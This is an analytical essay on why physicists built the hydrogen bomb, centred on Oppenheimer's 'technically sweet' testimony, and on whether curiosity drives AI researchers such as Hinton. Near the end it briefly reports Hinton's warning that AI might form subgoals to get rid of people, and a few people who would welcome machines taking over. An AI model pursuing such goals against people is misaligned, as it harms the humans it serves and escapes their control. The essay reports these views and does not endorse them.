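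Apart from the Berkeley meeting, every event that began a new period was political or military. This favours the institutional explanation, since discoveries in physics did not cause the reversals of 1945, 1947 or 1949. But Galison and Bernstein consider the 1951 design more important than the Korean War in the last period. They call it "the real turning point for most of the scientists" and name Fermi, Rabi and Bethe as the main opponents who now worked on the bomb.

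This is probably right about Bethe and perhaps about Rabi. It is harder to accept for Fermi, who was already working on the problem in 1950. The design may still have changed what he thought the work was for. Three men are also a small sample, though they were among the most important.

Galison and Bernstein explain the turning point mostly in terms of feasibility. In 1951 a bomb that had been extremely expensive, unwieldy and possibly unworkable became a project with a definite plan. They add that further open opposition had come to look futile. They also say that some physicists were attracted to the design for purely technical reasons, meaning its elegance, but do not name them.

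### Elegance and feasibility

The Teller–Ulam design was both elegant and feasible, which makes the two qualities easy to confuse. It compressed the fusion fuel instead of relying on heat alone, and this removed many of the old obstacles at once. A physicist could admire the design for solving so many problems so simply, and could conclude for the same reason that the bomb would work.

A design that worked for the Americans would also work for the Soviet Union, which strengthened the case for racing. Galison and Bernstein describe this as a competitive form of the "technological imperative", the belief that people will inevitably build whatever they can. According to this argument, one of the two countries would make the bomb, so American scientists had a duty to make sure theirs was first. A physicist who thought this way would have joined in 1951 even if he found the design ugly.

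The new design also greatly reduced the number of atomic bombs the United States would have to give up to build a hydrogen bomb. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, had told Congress that a single hydrogen bomb might require giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs. Scientists who had opposed the Super because it would weaken the existing arsenal lost much of that objection in 1951, whatever they thought of the physics.

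The same event therefore fits technical fascination, competition with the Soviet Union and ordinary concern about cost. Oppenheimer called the design sweet when he explained his own change of mind, but it was also workable and affordable. Knowing how physicists responded to a workable but clumsy design, or to an elegant one that failed, would help separate these explanations, but they had neither in 1951.

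Bethe's view of the invention weakens the argument about the Soviet Union. He thought luck had played a large part in it, and in 1954 he compared it to the discovery of fission, which had taken physicists by surprise. If he was right, the Americans' success was not very strong evidence that Soviet physicists would soon have the same idea. Garwin and Gottfried say that "one had to assume" they would, which describes a precaution more than a prediction. But the precaution was much more compelling after the design was found, because until 1951 Bethe could hope that there was no workable design for the Soviet Union to find.

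Wheeler, Fermi and the young theorists hired in 1950 all joined when the only design had serious problems. This is some evidence that the elegance of the later design was not the main reason scientists worked on the bomb. These early recruits may still have been fascinated by the problem, but they did not need a technically sweet solution to start.

There is less evidence from after the design. Conant, who had opposed the bomb on moral grounds, did not come to support it. When he left the GAC in June 1952, he wrote in his diary that "a bad business" was threatening to become "really bad". But he was a chemist and university president, and nobody was asking him to do the calculations, so he may never have had much chance to be tempted by the design's elegance.

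In September 1951 Los Alamos strongly urged Teller to direct the theoretical work for the first full test of the new design, but he left. Bethe writes that Teller wanted an earlier test date, disliked some of the people he would have to work with, and thought the laboratory was badly organised. Bethe's account may be unfair, because he had quarrelled with Teller by then and was defending Los Alamos. Teller still wanted the bomb, and he put his energy into the campaign for a second laboratory. But an elegant design, much of it his own, was not enough to make him stay and carry it out under conditions he disliked.

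The strongest evidence is still what Bethe said in February 1950, because he said it before the new design existed and it fits what he did later. He would probably also have returned to work on a clumsy but workable hydrogen bomb during a war, if he had believed that the Soviet Union could build one, though he might have stayed for less time or worked less hard. In his essay he called the development of the new design "sensationally rapid" and ranked it with what Los Alamos had achieved during the war. He could be proud of the work and still think it should never have been necessary.

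## Whether "technically sweet" was an explanation or an excuse

Before Hans Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb, he stated the reasons that might lead him to do so. Oppenheimer gave his best-known explanation nearly three years after he changed his mind, to a board that was deciding whether to restore his security clearance. His explanation may still be true, but it needs more checking than Bethe's.

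The new design of 1951 probably changed what Oppenheimer recommended. His phrase "technically sweet" is much less useful for explaining why he had opposed the bomb in 1949, and his general rule about scientists does not fit what he did in 1952.

### The hearing

Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged edition of the hearing transcript, reprints the letter in which Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, set out the case against Oppenheimer on 23 December 1953. Most of it concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives. In the last item, Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had reportedly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral grounds, and also by claiming that it was not feasible, that the country lacked the facilities and staff, and that it was politically undesirable. He had then reportedly continued to oppose the project after Truman ordered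 it, declined to cooperate fully, and helped persuade other scientists not to work on it.

A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer behind closed doors from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, the chairman, called the hearing an inquiry, not a trial, but Roger Robb, the lawyer who presented the case, cross-examined Oppenheimer like a prosecutor. Robb had letters from Oppenheimer's files, some of which Oppenheimer's lawyers had never seen. Gray had described the hearing as strictly confidential, so Oppenheimer probably did not expect the government to publish his testimony that June.

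The official transcript has some errors. It quotes Oppenheimer as saying "you can't make an anomalous rise twice", when he had apparently said "omelet", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*. But the stenographer is unlikely to have misheard "sweet", because Oppenheimer used the word on two different days.

### What Oppenheimer said

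On 13 April Oppenheimer's own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, questioned him about the GAC's advice of October 1949. Oppenheimer said that "lack of feasibility is not the ground on which we made our recommendations". He explained that the members had objected because they disliked the weapon, and not because they thought nobody could make it.

A little later he considered what the GAC would have written if it had known more, though he said such speculation was not very meaningful. In his judgment, people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and they argue about its use only once they have succeeded technically. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. He could not easily imagine that the GAC's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in late 1949 what they knew by early 1951, but he added that some of them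 might disagree.

Oppenheimer was answering a hypothetical question about a committee's report. People have since quoted his remark as a general confession about scientists, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has applied it to his own work. Oppenheimer did state it as a general rule, but his only other example was the atomic bomb, which is a poor one. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, told the same hearing that he and his colleagues had thought Germany was far ahead and that the first country to get the bomb would win the war. That belief could explain why almost nobody opposed making the bomb, whether or not the design was elegant.

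Oppenheimer returned to the subject on 16 April. He told Robb that even if the hydrogen bomb was technically "a sweet and lovely and beautiful job", he had still thought it a dreadful weapon. When Gray asked whether his concern had grown as the bomb became more practicable, Oppenheimer said the opposite. The 1949 programme, he said, had been "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, so its critics could also say that the bomb was unwelcome whether or not anyone could build it. By 1951 the programme was too sweet to argue about, and the only questions left were the military, political and humane ones about what to do with the bomb.

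This second version is more revealing than the famous one. Oppenheimer seems to be saying that the bad design had made it easier to raise an objection that he and his colleagues held for other reasons. Once there was a good design, they could no longer raise that objection in the same way, although nobody had answered it.

### Why a technical reason was safer

The GAC's legal function was to give technical advice. Oppenheimer told Robb that its members had put their wider views in annexes because they did not seem a proper part of the report, and he called the annexes "editorializing". Misjudging the physics was an ordinary mistake, but an adviser who let his conscience or politics affect his advice could be accused of exceeding his role, and in 1954 people might suspect him of worse.

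Technical advice was also hard for outsiders to dispute. Roscoe Wilson, an Air Force general who had served on a panel that Oppenheimer chaired, testified that the panel's technical reservations about an early hydrogen bomb "were simply not challengeable by the military". But Wilson had become so worried about the general pattern of Oppenheimer's advice that he went to the Director of Intelligence.

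Moral reasons were more dangerous for Oppenheimer to give because Robb had prepared for them. When Robb suggested that he had felt "moral revulsion" against the bomb, Oppenheimer said that was too strong. When Robb offered "moral qualms", he replied, "Let us leave the word 'moral' out of it." Robb then asked whether he had felt such qualms when he worked on the hydrogen bomb during the war, and when he helped to choose the target for the atomic bomb. Denying it would make his scruples of 1949 look like a pretext, but admitting it would mean explaining why he had gone ahead anyway. Oppenheimer admitted it, and called his scruples about Hiroshima "terrible".

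The board's decision suggests that Oppenheimer was right to be careful. Gray and Thomas Morgan, the majority, found him loyal but would not recommend restoring his clearance, citing his old associations and lack of candour among other reasons. On the hydrogen bomb, they said they had not tried to assess anyone's technical judgment. They were concerned that he might have used his influence where his convictions were "not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment". They also complained that after Truman's decision he had not shown the "enthusiastic support" they expected from the government's chief atomic adviser. Ward Evans, the third member, dissented and found no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development.

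The story of a sweet design also helped Oppenheimer answer the charge that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb. He testified that if the good ideas had not come in 1951, he did not think the United States would have had the bomb by 1954. If progress had depended on an invention that nobody could have produced on demand, the GAC's advice in 1949 had probably caused little delay.

"Technically sweet" may have been a convenient reason and still a true one. To judge whether it was true, we need some idea of how people come to explain their own choices.

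### How people explain their choices

In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as reasons that people give for their own conduct, and attribute to others, when somebody questions it. He rejected the usual view that a stated motive is a report on something inside a person. Each social setting has its own stock of acceptable reasons, which Mills called a vocabulary of motive. For example, "I wanted the money" might satisfy a business partner but offend a congregation.

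Mills thought such reasons could shape an act as well as excuse it afterwards, because people often ask themselves beforehand how they would justify it and may drop a plan they could not defend. This fits the GAC well. Its members needed an acceptable way to object to the bomb, and technical doubts were the kind of objection the AEC had appointed them to raise.

*Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) criticises Mills for linking these vocabularies too closely to social position and overlooking their connection with character. The hearing supports this criticism. Hartley Rowe, the engineer from United Fruit, had served on the GAC with Oppenheimer and signed the same annex. He told the board, "I don't like to see women and children killed wholesale". Rowe could say this more easily because his own clearance was not at stake, but the two men also differed in temperament.

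The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), arguing that people often do not know what caused their own behaviour. In one experiment they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In another experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They usually said they had named it because it was the best-known brand or because they liked the box.

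Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often pick a cause that seems plausible. In several of their studies, people who had only read a description of the situation gave about the same explanations as those who had been in it.

Critics have narrowed this conclusion considerably. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that each participant had usually seen only one version of an experiment, and so could not have made the comparison that showed the researchers the cause. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately on what they are paying attention to if asked at the time or soon afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks later questioned the stocking experiment. Shoppers may have looked from left to right and preferred the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the others. If so, they were not clearly wrong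 to deny that position itself had influenced them.

A physicist who has argued about a weapon for months surely knows his reasons better than a shopper knows why she chose a pair of stockings, but Oppenheimer was recalling in 1954 what he had thought in 1949 and 1951. The hearing showed how unreliable his memory could be. He testified that Glenn Seaborg, a fellow GAC member, had not given him his views before the October meeting. Robb then produced a letter in which Seaborg said he could not conclude that the country should not build the bomb. A week after Seaborg wrote it, Oppenheimer had told Conant that he had Seaborg's views in writing.

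### Scientists' accounts of each other

Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay, two British sociologists, studied a group of biochemists who disagreed about how cells store energy. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), they found that the same scientists described their work differently depending on the audience. In published papers, the data seemed to lead directly to the conclusions, but in interviews the scientists talked about hunches, friendships and rivalries. They also tended to attribute their own views to the evidence and their opponents' errors to things like stubbornness or ambition.

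The physicists and chemists in the hydrogen bomb dispute did the same. Wendell Latimer, the Berkeley chemist, could not understand how the GAC had reached its conclusions, and told the board that Oppenheimer's extraordinary power over people must be the reason. He thought even General Groves had been under Oppenheimer's influence. When a lawyer asked whether Oppenheimer had influenced him too, Latimer said he had not been in close enough contact. In October 1949 Oppenheimer had described Lawrence and Teller to Conant as "two experienced promoters". He attributed their enthusiasm to promotion and his own doubts to thinking about the country's war plans.

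Bethe's emphasis on inspiration and Teller's on natural development also suited their own sides in the quarrel over delay. At the hearing, Teller estimated that with moral support from people like Oppenheimer in 1945, the laboratory could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier. He conceded that claims about how the past might have gone are "not more justified but only less hazardous than statements about the future".

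Gilbert and Mulkay were interested in how accounts vary and did not try to decide which was correct. A historian who wants to know why Oppenheimer changed his mind has to go further. Their findings, together with those of Mills and Nisbett and Wilson, suggest four checks for a rationalization:

- Timing: did the person give the reason before the choice or close to it, or only when he later had to defend himself?
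- Audience: did he give the same reason to people who wanted to hear different things?
- Cost: did the reason do him any harm with the people he was talking to?
- Absence: what did he do when the supposed cause was missing?

Honest people sometimes fail the first three checks, perhaps because nobody asked them earlier or because the truth happened to be welcome. The fourth check, a version of the counterfactual test, deserves the most weight because it depends much less on what the person said.

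### Checking the remark

The best evidence for Oppenheimer on timing comes from Teller, who did him great damage at the hearing. Teller had gone to the Princeton meeting of June 1951 expecting Oppenheimer to oppose the programme again, but he testified that Oppenheimer "warmly supported this new approach". Teller also understood that Oppenheimer had said he would never have opposed the bomb if someone had suggested anything like this at the start. Teller may have heard this second-hand, but he had no reason to help Oppenheimer, so Oppenheimer was probably explaining himself this way long before anyone threatened his clearance.

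The evidence from 1949 counts more strongly against the remark's implication that Oppenheimer's objections then were technical. In his letter to Conant about the "miserable thing", eight days before the GAC met, he also wrote, "What concerns me is really not the technical problem." He worried that Congress and the military saw the bomb as the answer to the Soviet test. He then signed an annex saying that "a super bomb should never be produced".

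Robb pressed him on the word "never". Oppenheimer replied that he had not written it, and that he had meant the world would be better without hydrogen bombs. He also said the GAC had later made clear to the AEC that its opposition could not be permanent. The annex supports him a little, because its next sentence expresses a hope to avoid a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes", but that condition is unrelated to the quality of a design.

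The General Advisory Committee gave the bomb better than even odds, which supports the same conclusion, although the annex said success was "by no means certain". People who want their country to renounce a weapon they think will probably work are not objecting mainly to its design.

One sentence in the report complicates this, because the committee wrote there that its reasons "stem in large part from the technical nature of the super" and of the work needed to establish it as a weapon. The technical account that follows covers the bomb's unlimited power and the number of civilians it would kill, as well as the doubts about ignition, so the sentence is broader than the technical objection it appears to be when read alone. Oppenheimer also did not quote it in his defence in 1954, as he surely would have if he had been inventing a technical excuse. Instead, he told the board that feasibility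 had not been the ground for the advice.

Comparing what Oppenheimer told different audiences also gives a mixed result. He apparently gave the same reason for his change of mind to physicists in 1951 and to Gray's board in 1954. What he said about morality depended much more on who was asking. When Garrison questioned him on 13 April, he willingly read out Fermi and Rabi's statement that the bomb was wrong on "fundamental ethical principles". When Robb questioned him three days later, he wanted to avoid the word "moral".

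Oppenheimer's language also depended on which body he was advising. He testified that after Truman's order the GAC never again mentioned the moral and political issues in its reports. He raised them again in 1952 as chair of a State Department panel on disarmament, whose whole purpose was political argument. His language may have changed more between these committees than his views did.

The remark did Oppenheimer little harm with the board. He was telling men who suspected him of obstruction that he had stopped arguing as soon as the physics was good. This carried some risk, since Robb was trying to show that Oppenheimer's scruples were inconsistent. The remark has done far more harm to his reputation since, because it makes scientists sound irresponsible. But he could not easily have foreseen that in a closed hearing, so the later harm is not good evidence that he was being honest.

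The strongest evidence against Oppenheimer's explanation is that his position changed three times before there was any "technically sweet" design, which came only in 1951. In September 1944 he recommended that work on thermonuclear reactions go ahead "with vigor and diligence". In June 1945 he and three colleagues called the subject one of the most important that needed study. Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* quoted those words against the GAC. Oppenheimer opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in September 1945, supported a small programme from 1947, and opposed the bomb again in October 1949. The quality of the design cannot explain these changes, although his estimate of that quality did vary.

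Oppenheimer replied to Robb that the early work was exploration and "not the preparation of a weapon", and that in 1949 he had opposed only a crash programme. This makes him more consistent, since he had told Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the bomb and had supported studying it for most of the decade. But it does not explain the annex, which went well beyond opposing a crash programme.

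His behaviour in 1950 fits the remark better. According to Ulam's memoirs, Oppenheimer seemed rather glad to hear that the old design was in trouble. When Teller asked him to help recruit, he said he was neutral and suggested some people at his institute in Princeton, none of whom came. Luis Alvarez testified that at a meeting in December 1950 Oppenheimer had proposed waiting for the coming Pacific tests to fail and then stopping the programme. Oppenheimer denied that he had expected them to fail, but agreed that he had thought a hydrogen bomb "highly improbable" on the ideas then available. Six months later he was warmly supporting the work. The Korean War had been going on for a year by then, and the main change was in the design.

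But he did not follow his own rule for long. The disarmament panel he chaired in 1952, with Vannevar Bush among its members and McGeorge Bundy as its secretary, tried to have the first full test of a hydrogen bomb postponed. Its members thought a test would make an agreement with the Soviet Union much harder to reach, and that the decision should be left to the next president. The government went ahead on 1 November, three days before the election. The GAC had said in 1949 that only a test could show whether such a bomb worked, so the test was the technical success his rule referred to. Oppenheimer was therefore arguing about what to do before the technical success, even though he thought the design was too sweet to argue about.

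The remark is therefore fairly good evidence that the new design ended his opposition to developing the bomb, but weaker evidence that the design's elegance mattered. He told Gray that "when I saw how to do it", it was clear that one had to at least make the thing, and an inelegant design that worked would also have shown him how to do it.

### "The Russians would build it anyway"

Oppenheimer gave the board a second reason on the same day as his "technically sweet" remark. He said that if the GAC had known in 1949 what he knew in 1954, it would have thought it "almost hopeless to keep this resource out of the enemy hands", and should have recommended going ahead "full steam". Milestone Documents treats this as the main reason for his reversal in 1951. It deserves the same four checks, even though it sounds more responsible than enjoying a clever design.

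The Soviet explanation fits the timing less well than the design explanation does. Teller did not report Oppenheimer mentioning the Soviet Union at Princeton in 1951. In 1954 Oppenheimer said that the difficulty of stopping the Soviets was "clearer to me now", and by then they had tested a bomb that used some fusion. He may have been explaining his earlier view with a reason that he found convincing only later.

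Oppenheimer had a very favourable audience for this argument. Gray suggested it himself, asking whether it had not been reasonable to expect the Soviet Union to do anything that would increase its military strength, and Oppenheimer agreed. The argument implied that the GAC would have given different advice if it had known more, but so did his remark about sweetness.

The Soviet threat alone also does not explain Oppenheimer's change of mind well. He recommended thermonuclear research in 1944, when the Soviet Union was an ally. In October 1949, soon after the Soviets tested an atomic bomb, he signed an annex arguing that a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb was not a reason to build an American one, because American atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" for reprisals. The threat and a workable design together might have persuaded him, since the new design made a Soviet hydrogen bomb seem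 much more likely. That is probably the best explanation, and it needs both of the reasons he gave.

Other people also cited the Soviet threat, and it explains some of their choices better than others. The timing supports Bethe's account, because he named the danger while he was still refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence's is supported by the fact that his interest began with the Soviet test. The threat could explain Teller's interest in October 1949, but not during the war. Truman had probably decided before he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, so although the Soviet test was the main cause of his decision, the answer may have served mainly to justify it.

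Latimer's version shows how easily the argument can become an excuse. He testified that he had heard odds of up to a hundred to one against the bomb, and that he "didn't care what the odds were", because the nation's existence was at stake. Someone who reasons this way will support a weapon regardless of the evidence on whether anyone can build it, and could use the same argument for almost any weapon a rival might want.

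The argument that the Soviets would build it anyway also leaves out the effect of American work on theirs. Oppenheimer told Gray that the Soviet Union would have had a much stronger incentive to build a hydrogen bomb if it knew that the Americans were building one and had succeeded. He thought the Soviets would not have had the atomic bomb nearly so soon without the American example, the publicity and the espionage. He may have overestimated this effect for the hydrogen bomb, and by 1954 he said he no longer had an opinion about it. But if he was even partly right, the Soviets would have built the hydrogen bomb later without the American example, and the scientists who said they would build it anyway were helping to make it happen sooner.

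## The case that curiosity drives AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has explained his work on artificial intelligence with versions of both of Oppenheimer's explanations. In 2015 he said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, and in 2023 he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work anyway. He helped develop the methods behind today's AI systems and spent decades on them when they brought little money or prestige. That makes him the best example for people who think fascination with the work keeps AI researchers going even when they expect serious harm.

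Curiosity explains very well why Hinton and a few others kept this research going before it was profitable, but it explains less well why so many people joined later. Researchers at leading AI companies who spoke privately to a journalist in 2026 mostly gave other reasons for continuing.

### Hinton's answer in 2015

Hinton was working for Google when he gave the keynote speech at a 2015 conference on AI at the Royal Society in London. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of highly intelligent machines, also spoke. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation they had there. Hinton said he expected true AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the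 prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Hinton's remark is better evidence of motive than Oppenheimer's. Hinton was explaining work he was still doing, and no board was deciding his future. He also mentioned more respectable arguments but set them aside for one that made him look worse. But he smiled awkwardly as he spoke, and Oppenheimer's word was convenient to borrow, so he may have been joking at his own expense as well as describing his motives.

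Hinton gave this kind of answer more than once, though. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with whatever is technically sweet. He plainly thought the comparison fitted him, even if it had become a stock reply.

Hinton's remark is about technical fascination in general, because he was talking about discoveries that nobody had made yet, whereas Oppenheimer meant a design that already existed. In 2015 Hinton also thought the harm he expected was more than fifty years away if it depended on true AI, although he believed that intelligence agencies were already trying to abuse similar technology. Fascination may outweigh a distant danger much more easily than a close one.

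### What changed in 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. By then he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer, and he said part of him regretted his life's work. Prakash reports in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023) that Hinton told the New York Times he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Hinton called this an excuse and a consolation, which suggests that he thought of it afterwards. He did not say it had been his reason for doing the research. Somebody else would probably have made his most successful method work in the end, since several researchers had explored it since the 1960s. But very few people were trying in the early 1980s. When Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who later ran AI research at Meta, read a 1983 paper by Hinton and a colleague, he thought they were the only people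 in the world who understood the need for learning algorithms. Without Hinton, the technology might have arrived some years later.

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the danger was the main thing that changed before he left Google. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in March 2023 he said general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less. His fascination with the research was at least as strong as before, and he was astonished when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, explained one of his jokes. His departure is some evidence that curiosity was not enough to keep him at Google regardless of the risk. However, he was 75 and might have left soon anyway.

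Hinton remained interested in research. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview from October 2026, he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model took minutes to design and run an experiment that would once have taken him a week. In the same interview, he warned that governments might have only a year or two to prepare, and wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, as drug makers must.

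A month earlier he had warned that AI could turn against people even if nobody misused it, saying that it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). By November he was wondering whether "we would have been better off never developing it" (quoted in TechRadar, *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*).

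Hinton is clearly still curious despite his fear. But trying out an old idea is a much smaller choice than helping a company build a more powerful system. He also told his October interviewer that AI was already so valuable in science, medicine and education that people should not reject it because of its risks. So even Hinton has a reason for using AI other than fascination.

### The years before the money

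The best evidence for curiosity is Hinton's work before anyone offered him large sums of money for it. He started working on neural networks as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972. A neural network is a program, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns by changing the strength of the connections between many simple units. Most AI researchers at the time tried to write down knowledge as symbols and rules instead. The National Academies profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) calls his view at that time "close to scientific heresy".

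Rothman reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) that most researchers thought neural networks were mildly interesting at best and a waste of time at worst. Hinton recalled that "you couldn't do it" at MIT, Berkeley or Stanford. Wright remembers him in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026) as an obscure scientist with an approach outside the mainstream.

Progress was slow because it depended on how much a computer could learn overnight, which was often not much. At Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, Hinton spent much of his research budget on one computer powerful enough to run a network. He thought the project might succeed a century later, after his death. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave him a Nobel Prize in 2024, it noted that he had continued through the 1990s, when other scientists lost interest, according to the University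 of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*.

Pay is a very poor explanation for Hinton's choice of neural networks. He could have chosen a more fashionable branch of AI and would probably have found it easier to win jobs and recognition. In an oral history for the University of Edinburgh, he recalled that Edinburgh had been Britain's only well-funded centre for AI. He later held professorships, and from 2004 to 2013 he directed a research programme funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He needed these institutions to do his work, but they do not explain why he chose it.

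He also described motives other than curiosity. He told Rothman that he had always had to force himself to do science, because his family expected him to succeed at it. There was some joy in the work, he said, but "it was mostly anxiety". His family included several well-known scientists, and his father was extremely competitive. Family pressure might explain why he worked so hard, but it would have been a strange reason to choose a subject that most of his colleagues dismissed.

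Conviction seems to have mattered as much as enjoyment. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" to him that neural networks could work, because the brain learns with neurons. Bethe similarly said that Teller's "persistent belief" kept work on the hydrogen bomb going when its design was failing. But Teller was also worried about the Soviet Union, and Hinton had no comparable reason to hurry.

### An elegant method and one that worked

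The physicists of 1951 had a design that was both elegant and workable, so it is hard to tell which quality attracted them. Hinton had two methods, one elegant and the other workable. In the early 1980s he and Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine, a network that learned by comparing real examples with ones it generated. Hinton loved it and hoped the brain learned in a similar way. He told Rothman, "If I was God, I'd make it true." But larger versions tended to break down because they relied so much on randomness.

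The other method was backpropagation, which traces a network's errors backwards through its layers and adjusts the connections that contributed to them. Hinton and two colleagues published an influential paper on it in 1986. He found it "so unsatisfying intellectually", but it worked better, and he used it. Understanding the brain was one of his main reasons for doing the research, but backpropagation was not a plausible account of how the brain learns, as he and his colleagues acknowledged in the paper.

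Elegance therefore mattered less to Hinton than Oppenheimer's phrase suggests, since he chose a successful method over a beautiful one. Researchers also disagree about what is elegant. LeCun thought the Boltzmann machine was ugly and backpropagation was "super clean". Both men wanted to find out whether networks could learn, and they were willing to use a method that one of them disliked.

But Hinton did not think his work was dangerous in those years. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous computer was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. His early career shows that he would do the research without much reward, but not that he would have done so while expecting a disaster.

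By 2015, when he did expect serious harm, he was working for Google, which had bought his three-person company for $44 million in 2013. He had bought an island with some of the money and probably no longer needed a salary, so pay is a weak explanation for his ten years there. Status, good colleagues and powerful computers may have mattered more, and those are institutional incentives too.

### Researchers who joined later

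In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Companies soon began hiring people who could do similar work. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that they were recruiting PhDs so quickly that people feared universities would have no top researchers left.

Most of today's AI researchers entered the field after this, so Hinton's motives are a poor guide to theirs. Anyone who took up neural networks in 1985 must have found them interesting, because there were few other reasons to do so. Researchers who started in 2020 may have been equally interested, but they could also expect very good jobs.

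Neural networks became more interesting and better paid at about the same time, when they began to work, so the timing does not prove that researchers came to the field for the money. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that it would take at least twenty years of research before a computer could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions for photographs. A student who knew nothing about salaries might well have changed subjects after seeing that.

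Hinton thinks curiosity still drives researchers. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026; earlier version August 2025) quotes him as saying that company owners are driven by "short-term profits". He said researchers want to solve problems that arouse their curiosity. They have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or make convincing videos, and do not start by asking about the future of humanity.

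If Hinton is right, profit explains why companies authorise the research, and curiosity explains why scientists join and continue it. Similarly, Truman approved the hydrogen bomb without any technical interest in it. In 2015 Hinton described researchers who see a danger but find the science too sweet to give up, whereas here he describes researchers who are busy with the next problem and rarely think about the danger. Victor Weisskopf recalled that his own misgivings at Los Alamos faded as the daily work absorbed him.

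Investors can also be fascinated by AI, so the division between greedy owners and curious researchers is probably too neat. In its early days DeepMind, the British AI company that Google later bought, could not find investors because it had no product or business plan. Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist, eventually backed it, partly because he thought inventing a general artificial intelligence would be one of the coolest things anyone could do. It is unusual, though, for investors to ignore the lack of a business plan.

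### Jasmine Sun's interviews

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies for about an hour each about their views on AI and its effects. Some were friends and others strangers, and all spoke off the record. She described the results on 4 June 2026 in an interview hosted by Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

These researchers are the right people to ask because many of them expect AI to cause serious harm. Sun found that most people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She said it is "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies that AI has something like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. She asked them why they were building it and whether that felt contradictory.

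Optimism was one of the more common answers. Many researchers think that if AI goes well, it will end disease, make goods very cheap and free people from work they dislike. They accept the risks and disruption because they think a much better world is worth them.

Many also believe that advanced AI is inevitable because if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on. Some conclude that they should take part to make the technology safer. Some also want to secure a financial stake in the future before AI makes most people's labour worth less.

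Outside these interviews, Sun heard a rarer view from a few influential people in the wider AI community, who either did not much care whether humans stayed in control or would prefer machines to take over. One man complained that everyone at a conference was worried about what would happen to humans, while he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun does not think this view is common inside the companies.

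Curiosity is not among the main motives Sun reports. The closest example is a man who told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. She suspects that some people become indifferent to human control partly because they find that position a more interesting thought experiment. This is a kind of fascination, but with an imagined future rather than a technical problem.

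Curiosity is missing from Sun's list, which is some evidence against Hinton's account. The people she interviewed may not have mentioned it because she was asking them to justify work that might do terrible harm, and "I enjoy it" is a bad justification. They may also have taken their enjoyment for granted. But they were speaking off the record, and some admitted to wanting money, which is not much more flattering. If fascination had been the main reason for many of them, a few would probably have said so, as Hinton did to a reporter. Sun did not say how many people gave each answer, so her interviews are better evidence of the range of motives than of which is most common.

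A researcher who sincerely expects AI to cure diseases has a moral reason to continue, separate from curiosity or pay, and would presumably reconsider if she stopped believing it. Believing that AI is inevitable removes a reason to refuse but doesn't supply a reason to take part. Someone who thinks AI will arrive whatever he does could still become a teacher. He needs another motive to build it himself, which could be money, the hope of making it safer, or curiosity he did not mention.

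### Researchers who do not expect serious harm

Some people would object that if most AI researchers think their work does more good than harm, they are doing what they believe is right, and we don't need a special attraction to explain why they do it despite their fears.

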